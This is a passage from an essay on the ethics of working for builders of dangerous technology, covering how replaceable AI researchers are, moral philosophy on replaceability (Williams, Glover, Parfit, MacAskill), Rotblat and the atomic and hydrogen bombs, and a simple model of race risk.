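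None of these studies measured the replacement's values. Jäger and colleagues could observe a recruit's age, experience and occupation, and the studies of scientists measured research output. Someone who takes a job to keep out a reckless candidate needs to know whether the next person would approve a dangerous test. Publication counts don't show this, and a less careful researcher might even publish more.

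### Scarce researchers in AI

The market for AI researchers suggests that some of them are very hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes the best of them as extraordinarily scarce. In 2025, competition between companies pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can also get favourable terms for receiving their shares, and companies let them air their views on the AI race in public. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

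High pay is some evidence that a researcher is hard to replace, since a company would hardly pay so much if the runner-up were just as good and would accept an ordinary salary. But the runner-up may be only slightly worse, because a small advantage in skill can be worth a fortune if it improves a product with a billion users. A company may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor, and a researcher who moves between frontier companies does not change the number of people in the field. Pay also reflects what a researcher is worth to the employer, which may differ greatly from what the researcher's safety work is worth to the public.

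"Someone else will do it" is a weak excuse for capabilities work by the few people who receive such offers, because their refusal could slow a company down. Because they are hard to replace, their safety work is also more valuable and their employer has reason to listen to them. Their pay is weak evidence of how replaceable an ordinary engineer on a safety team is. Employers still set limits in this market. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

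### AI as the replacement

If a researcher declines a post, a company may now be able to give some of the work to an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

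*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation, so the estimate relies on Anthropic's own model to assess its own contribution. People still have to assign and supervise the work that Claude leads, so the 26% figure does not mean that the company could dispense with a quarter of its researchers.

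METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell which jobs AI had taken over.

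Researchers who mainly carry out other people's plans are probably becoming easier to replace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published earlier in 2026, describes research on a safety problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The expected results ranged from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. If a junior researcher declines a job running such experiments, the company might buy more computing power instead of hiring the runner-up. The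 refusal would then do little harm to the company or to its safety research.

People who choose the problems may come to matter more as AI speeds up experiments. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of running experiments and 10 hours of deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If AI cuts the 90 hours to almost nothing, the same staff can complete nearly ten projects in the time one used to take. A team of ten that loses a member still loses a tenth of its output, but that tenth is nearly ten times as much work as before. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

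Whether the remaining staff become harder to replace depends on how many people can do the work that AI cannot. If most programmers can learn to direct AI agents well, a company will have plenty of candidates for each post. But if only a few have the necessary judgement, their decisions will affect much more work than before, and losing one will harm the company.

AI may take over some of that judgement too. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion of the company's best model above the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favoured the models because it included only poor human choices. At 127 other moments, when people had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20%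 of the time. Good human judgement was therefore still hard to replace in April, but Claude has taken the lead on far more research since then. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress would accelerate or level off if research were automated.

An insider who relies on being hard to replace may therefore have limited time. A threat to resign loses force once the employer can do the same work with software. Influence over what the software does may last longer. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal research platform. In a sample week in July, it devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety, and 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI. The company calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capabilities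 research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. A safety specialist who persuaded the company to double the 6% share might achieve more than one who ran experiments alongside the agents.

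## Moral responsibility for work that someone else would do

Suppose that if a candidate turned down a post, the builder would hire someone just as able within weeks. Philosophers disagree about whether this would excuse a candidate who took the post, partly because they disagree about how to count consequences and partly because they disagree about whether anything besides consequences matters.

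### George and the keener rival

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to go out to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with greater zeal. Alarm about this rival is one of his reasons for helping George. George's wife sees nothing particularly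 wrong with the research.

In this case premise 2 is true by design, and the headcount effect is zero. A utilitarian, who judges an act only by the good and harm that result, will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong.

Williams attacked the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses the job, the doctrine makes him responsible for the rival's extra zeal. Williams objected that the doctrine overlooks the rival as a person with aims of his own, and that it makes what George does with his life depend on the rival's enthusiasm for weapons.

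Williams used the word integrity for acting from one's deepest convictions. George may have built his life around opposing such weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and tells George to give it up if doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thought this demand absurd, because it would cut George off from the convictions that make his actions his own. His objection did not depend on George being miserable in the job, since a utilitarian could dismiss that misery as irrational if taking the job were right.

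Williams reached a different answer in his second case. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty inhabitants. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right and Jim should shoot, though he did not think this obvious. He left open why the cases differ, but suggested that it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present, or hypothetical, future or elsewhere. An engineer who joins a dangerous project to prevent a disaster falls somewhere between George and Jim. The lives at stake may far outnumber the captives in Jim's case, but they are as remote as the victims of George's laboratory, and nobody has promised to spare them if the engineer joins.

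### Glover's bandits

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but truthfully says that someone else would otherwise do the work. Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find this excuse very hard to refute, even though a hired killer could use it too.

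Another excuse people sometimes make is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms about doing this again, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person causes a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction by itself. If a thousand equally productive engineers bring forward the release of a dangerous system by a year, each is responsible for almost nine hours of that year.

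This does not settle the scientist's case, because someone else will fill the job if the scientist refuses it, whereas each bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean on every plate. Glover therefore looked for other effects of refusing. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the rival would probably not do if turned down. A refusal on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas a disappointed runner-up would only complain about the shortage of jobs. The scientist could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job but plans to work just fast enough to avoid dismissal has to deceive colleagues every day, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of their life.

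Glover thought these effects usually favour refusal, but not always. An obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work might do more good by accepting the job. That description nearly fits George, and Glover would decide his case by weighing the consequences.

He was also suspicious of people who refuse on the principle that evil must not come about through them, which he took from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture. He thought they may be too possessive about their own virtue, and illustrated this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel uses an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

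In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replied that people are self-indulgent when they care more about their image of themselves as virtuous than about anyone else, a fault that utilitarians can have too. Someone who refuses weapons work out of horror at what the weapons do is thinking about the victims. Williams added that nobody can have such feelings wholeheartedly and also set them aside whenever a calculation requires it.

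This matters to anyone who wants insiders to stop dangerous projects. A safety engineer who will take any job because someone else would do it could use the same reasoning to approve a dangerous launch, since another reviewer would probably sign. People who can refuse to sign may also find it hardest to accept the job.

### Harm that people do together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected the assumption that only the effects of a single act can make that act right or wrong. In his example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

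Parfit's central example has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. No torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but the victims suffer as much as before. Parfit thought each of these Harmless Torturers was acting just as wrongly as before. Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) applied the argument to the many people who suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible harm after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal.

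Everyone takes part in these examples, but the runner-up for a job doesn't do the work. Another of Parfit's cases is closer to George's. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this, and can save a third person by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought that Y should do it and that X was the real murderer. His rule is that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently, which in this case is X alone.

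The rule is lenient when applied to a laboratory. If the director could have cancelled the programme, the director alone is the smallest group, and none of the chemists belongs to it. Torturers whose commander could have called them off would be excused in the same way. Parfit's separate principle condemns the Harmless Torturers because each knows that enough others will join in to cause great suffering. It would seem to condemn the chemists too, but he did not design it for cases where a substitute would take each person's place.

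Parfit accepted that replacement can change what a person should do. Suppose I am one of four people who can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth rescuer will take my place, I should go and save ten other people elsewhere. Similarly, a safety engineer might do better to take a useful job that nobody else wants if the next candidate for the safety job is equally good.

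He also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are high. If each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, many reactors with many components will soon produce one. A safety engineer can use this point to defend years of work that will probably never avert a disaster, but it also means that a capabilities engineer has to count the small chance that their work will cause one.

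### The policy objection

Suppose a weapons project needs 50 specialists and the country has 80. Sixty of them wish the project did not exist, but each reasons that someone else would take the job if they refused. Each is right, because a single refusal leaves 79 candidates. But if all 60 refuse, only 20 remain and the project stalls. According to the policy objection, people in this position should judge the policy they are all following as well as their own act.

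Parfit thought that people who do the best thing available, given what others do, may still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade its members to act. This suggests that the sixty specialists have a duty to organise. After the first 30 refusals, there are still 50 people to fill the 50 posts, so a specialist who refuses quietly and alone may achieve nothing.

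Glover was sceptical of asking "What if everyone did that?" He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist refused weapons work, the research would end, but a scientist may be deciding whether to accept a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. Once the description includes that fact, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. Other philosophers proposed leaving some facts about other people's behaviour out of the description. Glover replied that this could lead to much worse results. A state might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and be destroyed because the others kept their weapons.

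The policy objection is weakest when enough people would proceed regardless. If the project needs only 20 specialists, the 20 who have no scruples can staff it. If the other 60 refuse, the project will still go ahead, but without anyone who might have urged caution. Williams thought that other people's motives in a case like George's were probably fixed already. If AI systems take over more of the research, a project will need fewer people, and a boycott will have to include more of the field to succeed.

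But some people do change their minds when they see what others do. Glover called this effect a spiral when it repeats. For example, when voters desert a small party, its losses drive away more voters. Refusals might spread in the same way, although it is often impossible to predict when a spiral will start.

Fairness may also count against breaking a boycott. If colleagues give up good salaries to keep it going, someone who takes one of the vacant jobs profits from their sacrifice. Glover accepted complaints of unfairness when a shirker makes others work harder, as when people are pushing a car uphill, but rejected them when shirking doesn't add to anyone else's work, as when a party wins easily without one supporter's vote. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) give the opposing view that unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody.

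### MacAskill's replies

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. On this view, a person may not do damaging work for the sake of the good it makes possible.

MacAskill replied that taking a competitive job is more like Jim's choice than the surgeon's, because the surgeon's victim would otherwise live, whereas the damage from a competitive job would happen anyway. If the people at risk understood this, he argued, they would ask the altruist to take the job, just as the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer.

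Sometimes a newcomer harms different people than the replacement would have. MacAskill's example is a trader whose wheat speculation hurts the poor, but who trades only to earn money for charity. He argued that she foresees the harm without intending it. If she does less damage than her replacement would, he compared her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, he compared her to a bomber who destroys an ammunition factory and foreseeably kills civilians. In that case the benefit must be much greater than the harm, and he did not think saving 101 civilians would justify killing 100.

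The first reply depends on a headcount effect near zero. If the effect is two thirds, much of the damage would not have happened otherwise, and the people at risk have far less reason to want the altruist to take the job. The second reply suits AI better than weapons, because a capabilities engineer does not want a catastrophe, whereas a chemist who makes a nerve agent more lethal is improving its ability to kill.

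A further objection is that someone who knowingly helps with a wrong is complicit in it, even if the wrongdoers could have managed without the help. Parfit's account of joint harm is one way to explain this. MacAskill used Schindler's case to show that working for an immoral organisation is not always immoral. He thought Schindler was right to run the factories even if he could instead have escaped, saving far fewer people. But Schindler deliberately made the factories inefficient and saved people he could name, so an employee who does the job well in the hope of gaining influence has a weaker defence.

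MacAskill granted, for the sake of argument, that Williams was right about George, but denied that most people choosing a career are like him. Many graduates have no deep objection to oil or finance, and others have an objection that rests on a mistake. If a campaigner hates oil companies because she wants to limit climate change, and an oil salary would let her do more to limit it, her deeper commitment is a reason to take the job. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. But Engels's job probably did little to strengthen capitalism, whereas George would be developing the weapons himself.

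Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm.

### Three jobs at one builder

Suppose the builder of a product that might kill a great many people is hiring a cook, a safety engineer and a capabilities engineer. If a candidate turned down any of these jobs, an equally competent person would take it.

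The cook has the best excuse, because even if every cook refused, the engineers would bring their own food and the project would continue. Parfit remarked that the poisoned man would also have escaped harm if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that this does not make Astaire one of the people who harmed him. The cook is only slightly closer to the project than Astaire was to the poisoning. A cook who had spent years campaigning against the company could still refuse for reasons of integrity. Engineers in supporting roles cannot claim this distance so easily. *Have you thought about engineers at frontier labs*, a comment in an online discussion, argues that engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic have too much initiative to work on products or operations without furthering the company's central mission.

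The safety engineer does not need an excuse if the work reduces the danger overall. How far the policy objection applies depends on whether the builder would go ahead without any safety staff. If it would, a joint refusal by safety engineers would make the product more dangerous. But if regulators or customers would reject a product that no safety team had examined, the safety engineers are helping to make the project possible, and together they could stop it. Whether integrity is a reason to refuse depends on whether the engineer objects to all development or only to careless development.

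People are not necessarily obliged to take a safety job, even one that would do good. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi describes Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for approval of a drug that might prolong the lives of hundreds of newborn babies a year. Cholbi thinks she may choose laboratory research that she enjoys more, partly because several of her classmates could do the lobbying. In his view, people owe a fair share of the effort to improve the world, and they do not owe more when others do less. By this reasoning, a safety engineer could decline a post even if the next candidate were careless. But Cholbi also thinks some jobs are wrong in themselves, such as research to make biological weapons more lethal, and that taking one would be wrong even if a more eager candidate would otherwise fill it.

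The capabilities engineer who hopes to be a moderating voice has the weakest case. The engineer's daily work adds to the danger, while any moderating effect depends on occasional conversations with people who may not listen. If all the capabilities engineers refused, there would be no product. A utilitarian could still approve if someone else would certainly take the job and the engineer's advice were likely enough to prevent a much greater harm. Williams might still object if the engineer deeply opposed the work.

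The moral theories disagree most when the builder is certain to fill the post with someone worse. If a refusal would leave a harmful post empty, a utilitarian would normally agree with Williams and Cholbi that the engineer should refuse. The headcount effect at frontier AI companies is probably well above zero, so few capabilities engineers there can be as sure as George that refusing would only give the job to a worse candidate.

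## "Someone else will build it": the race premise and the atomic bomb

If enough engineers refuse to work for one builder, it may have to stop, but another builder can carry on. The race premise is that a less careful rival will build the technology anyway. It combines three claims, all of which must be true for the argument to work: a rival exists, the rival is close, and the technology would be more dangerous in the rival's hands. There is no reason to hurry if a reckless rival is thirty years behind, a possibility Alexander raised in 2022, or if a close rival is just as careful.

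The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of the premise. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to have given up trying to build one.

### The fear of a German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might set off an enormous explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind. The Independent quotes him as later recalling, "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". He was thinking of German scientists, who had done much of the work on fission. That August he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Wertenstein left the decision to Rotblat but said he would not do such work himself.

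Germany overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, began experiments under the physicist James Chadwick. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he wanted the Allies to have the bomb so that nobody would use it. He believed that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it.

All three claims were reasonable in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists and a uranium project, its government was murderous, and nobody outside could tell how far the work had got. But Germany was not close to building a bomb. Rotblat wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) that the German project never got off the ground and that Germany had practically abandoned it as early as 1942. When he reached the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944, the Americans had no competitor.

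Rotblat began to suspect this as soon as he arrived. The Americans needed vast amounts of money, labour and industry, and still had a long way to go. Germany, which was losing the war, could hardly do the same. This favours joining, because an insider who learns how hard a technology is to build can better judge how close a rival might be. But Rotblat stayed for most of the year, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. A small chance that a terrible rival will succeed is hard to dismiss, and it can justify almost any amount of further work.

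Rotblat had unusually good information because Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, passed him intelligence. Chadwick once asked him whether strange German structures on the French and Belgian coasts could be meant for bombarding London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that they could not. In the autumn of 1944, Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat then asked to leave the project. Rotblat was sure that Chadwick told him in October, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts the conversation in November.

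Most of his colleagues had no such informant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, became convinced around the end of November that there was no German bomb. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), wrote that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news to keep the scientists working. Groves thus had a motive to conceal that the race was over and some power to do so.

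Groves may already have had another rival in mind. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 memoir, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He admitted in 1985 that he might not have the exact words, and in 1989 he remembered Groves describing this as only one purpose of the project. But the remark is plausible, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

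Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner, and thought he more likely left because of the news about Germany. That explanation fits Rotblat's own account of why he had joined.

### What Rotblat's departure changed

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the Department of Energy's history, he was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, one task in a project that employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves saw even the scientists' crucial work as one of many components. The pace of the project did not slacken when Germany surrendered, either.

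A resignation can also make colleagues think again, but the authorities prevented Rotblat's from doing so. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that dates in the dossier were false, and the chief admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who had been trapped in Poland since the start of the war. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, stayed on at Los Alamos while he was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

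Rotblat may also not have resigned for moral reasons alone. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Chadwick partly pushed him out. The British and Americans were quarrelling about French scientists on the project, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing people who were not British from his team, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also wanted his skills at Liverpool. After returning, Rotblat spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than his own account but no less noble. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what an open resignation on principle might have achieved.

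Rotblat asked why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off worrying about later wars until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

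None of these reasons depended on Germany. People had come to Los Alamos because of the race premise, and they stayed for other reasons after it was no longer true. Anyone who joins a builder because of a rival would therefore do well to decide beforehand what news about the rival would make them leave.

Rotblat had much more influence as an opponent than as an insider, though it took him years to gain it. After Hiroshima he turned to medical physics and helped to set up Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association. The association lost its force when the British government decided to build its own bomb, because vice-presidents close to the establishment blocked anti-nuclear statements. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat analysed the fallout and worked out how the bomb produced so much of it, which the American authorities had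 tried to conceal.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell then recruited Rotblat to sign a manifesto against nuclear war, which Albert Einstein also signed. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the 1955 press conference because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met at Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, private discussions between scientists on both sides of the Cold War. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, credits them with helping to bring about the 1963 partial test ban and the 1972 treaties on biological weapons and anti-ballistic missiles. Rotblat and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

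Governments had their own reasons for signing those treaties, so nobody can say how much Pugwash contributed. But Rotblat's career suggests that someone can join the builders of a technology, learn how it works, and later use that knowledge and standing to oppose it. Leaving also hurt him, because the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the Nuclear Museum.

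Underwood reports that after the war Rotblat also rejected his original reasoning, having decided that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, who would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. So even if a dangerous rival is close to building a technology, building it first may not provide any protection.

### Refusing to join and objecting from inside

Some physicists never joined the bomb project. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names Max Born and Lise Meitner among those who refused any part in it. Meitner, an Austrian exile in Sweden, had worked out the physics of fission with her nephew Otto Frisch. Frisch went to Los Alamos, but she declined to go. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome, refused an invitation to join the Allied work in Canada. He later turned from physics to studying fossils and plants.

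Their refusals do not seem to have delayed the bomb, and secrecy kept them from becoming a public protest. They look wise partly because Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. If Germany had been a year from success and enough Allied physicists had also refused, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs. Someone who refuses out of deep conviction, as George did in Williams's example, may accept that risk, but someone who refuses because of the likely consequences needs to know how close the rival is.

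Other scientists objected from inside the project. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Franck Report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The committee asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians, suggested demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first, and called for international control of nuclear energy. Its members worried about another arms race and feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. They expected other countries to need perhaps three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

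Leo Szilard, a leading member of the committee, had helped start the race. In 1939 he and Einstein drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In July 1945 he circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Seventy scientists signed it, but it did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

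These scientists could advise but had no authority to stop anything. By then the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work, so its staff had little left to withhold. The project's scientists also disagreed among themselves. A panel that included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the government that it could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

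The protest had more effect after the war. According to Rotblat's history of Pugwash, many scientists reacted to the bombings by forming groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control. The debates over control led to an official American proposal for an international authority to develop atomic energy, but the United Nations failed to agree on one.

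### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test in August 1949 made the race premise much stronger. It showed that the United States had a rival, ruled by Stalin, that had caught up sooner than many Americans expected. The United States now had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The New York Review of Books recounts that the committee recommended against a crash programme despite the Soviet test.

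The majority argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from making one, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. It also hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote a separate opinion, called the weapon evil in any light. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test. The committee doubted that finishing first would make the country much safer, though it did not deny that the Soviet Union was a dangerous rival.

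Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. According to the usual account of the deciding meeting, which took about seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said they could, he asked nothing more and replied that in that case there was no choice. The committee had already answered that argument.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Rotblat (1998) wrote that this time the Russians were close behind the Americans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from developing it, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the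 United States could safely have waited. Both may be right, because an American delay might have done little harm even if the Soviet Union would have built the weapon anyway.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, took both sides in turn. In 1949 Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate, asked him to join the work. Bethe talked it over with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that even if their side won a war fought with such weapons, the world that remained would not be worth preserving. Bethe declined, and publicly opposed the bomb after Truman decided to develop it.

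The Korean War began in June 1950 and changed Bethe's mind. He began helping with the research, hoping at first to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which would have ended the race for both sides. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and Bethe helped develop it. He said in a 1968 interview that someone else would have done the work if he had not, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He also said he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

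Bethe did become such a force. He advised President Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban and took part in the 1958 technical talks with the Soviet Union. His work on the hydrogen bomb probably made officials more willing to listen to him, but he already had great standing from the war and might have had much the same influence without that work.

### A model of the race

A simple model shows what the race premise has to prove. Suppose that either a careful or a careless builder will be in the lead when the technology becomes dangerous. Let q be the probability that the careful one leads. Then:

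Risk of catastrophe = q × (risk if the careful builder leads) + (1 − q) × (risk if the careless builder leads)

Someone who joins the careful builder raises q by some amount d. But the extra work may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety, which adds an amount a to both risks. Since one builder or the other will lead, the added risk applies in full. The benefit is d multiplied by the difference between the two risks. So:

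Change in risk = a − d × (risk if careless leads − risk if careful leads)

Suppose the risk is 10% if the careful builder leads and 30% if the careless one does, and that joining raises the careful builder's chance of leading by 5 percentage points. Joining then removes 1 point of risk, which is 5% of the 20-point difference. If it also adds more than 1 point by speeding up the race, it does more harm than good. If the careful builder's chance of leading (q) starts at 50%, the risk starts at 20%. It falls to 19% if joining does not speed up the race, and rises to 21% if joining adds 2 points. These figures and those in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real technology.

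| Risk if careful builder leads | Risk if careless builder leads | Rise in careful builder's chance of leading | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 30% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 30% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| 1% | 50% | 5 points | 2.45 points |
| 10% | 30% | 0 points | 0 points |

The last row describes Los Alamos in late 1944, if one treats Germany as the careless builder. Germany had dropped out, so more work could not improve the Allies' chance of beating it, and any added risk had no offsetting benefit. Some of that risk came from the Soviet Union, because the race against Germany had helped to start a second race with the Soviets. The physicist Georgy Flyorov had urged Stalin to start a bomb project in 1942 because he suspected that the Western Allies had one, and Fuchs's information later helped the Soviet designers.

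A single engineer changes the risk and the careful builder's chance of leading only slightly, but Glover argued that tiny shares of a harm still count. Whether joining helps depends on the ratio between the two changes. If the risk is 10% when the careful builder leads and 30% otherwise, joining helps only if it adds less than a fifth of a percentage point of risk for each percentage point it adds to the careful builder's chance of leading.

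The ratio differs by job. A capabilities engineer usually strengthens the company's lead by making AI advance faster. A security specialist who stops rivals from stealing the company's models can protect the lead while slowing the race. A safety engineer may not affect the lead but can make the company's own system less dangerous. If the careful builder has a 50% chance of leading and the safety engineer's work lowers its risk by 2 points, total risk falls by 1 point. If the rival adopts the same method with the same success, total risk falls by 2 points.

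The model assumes that somebody will build the technology. Opponents hope to make both builders slow down or stop, which could remove more risk than changing which of them leads. If joining a builder makes an agreement to slow down or stop less likely, that loss should be counted in *a*.

### The race between AI companies

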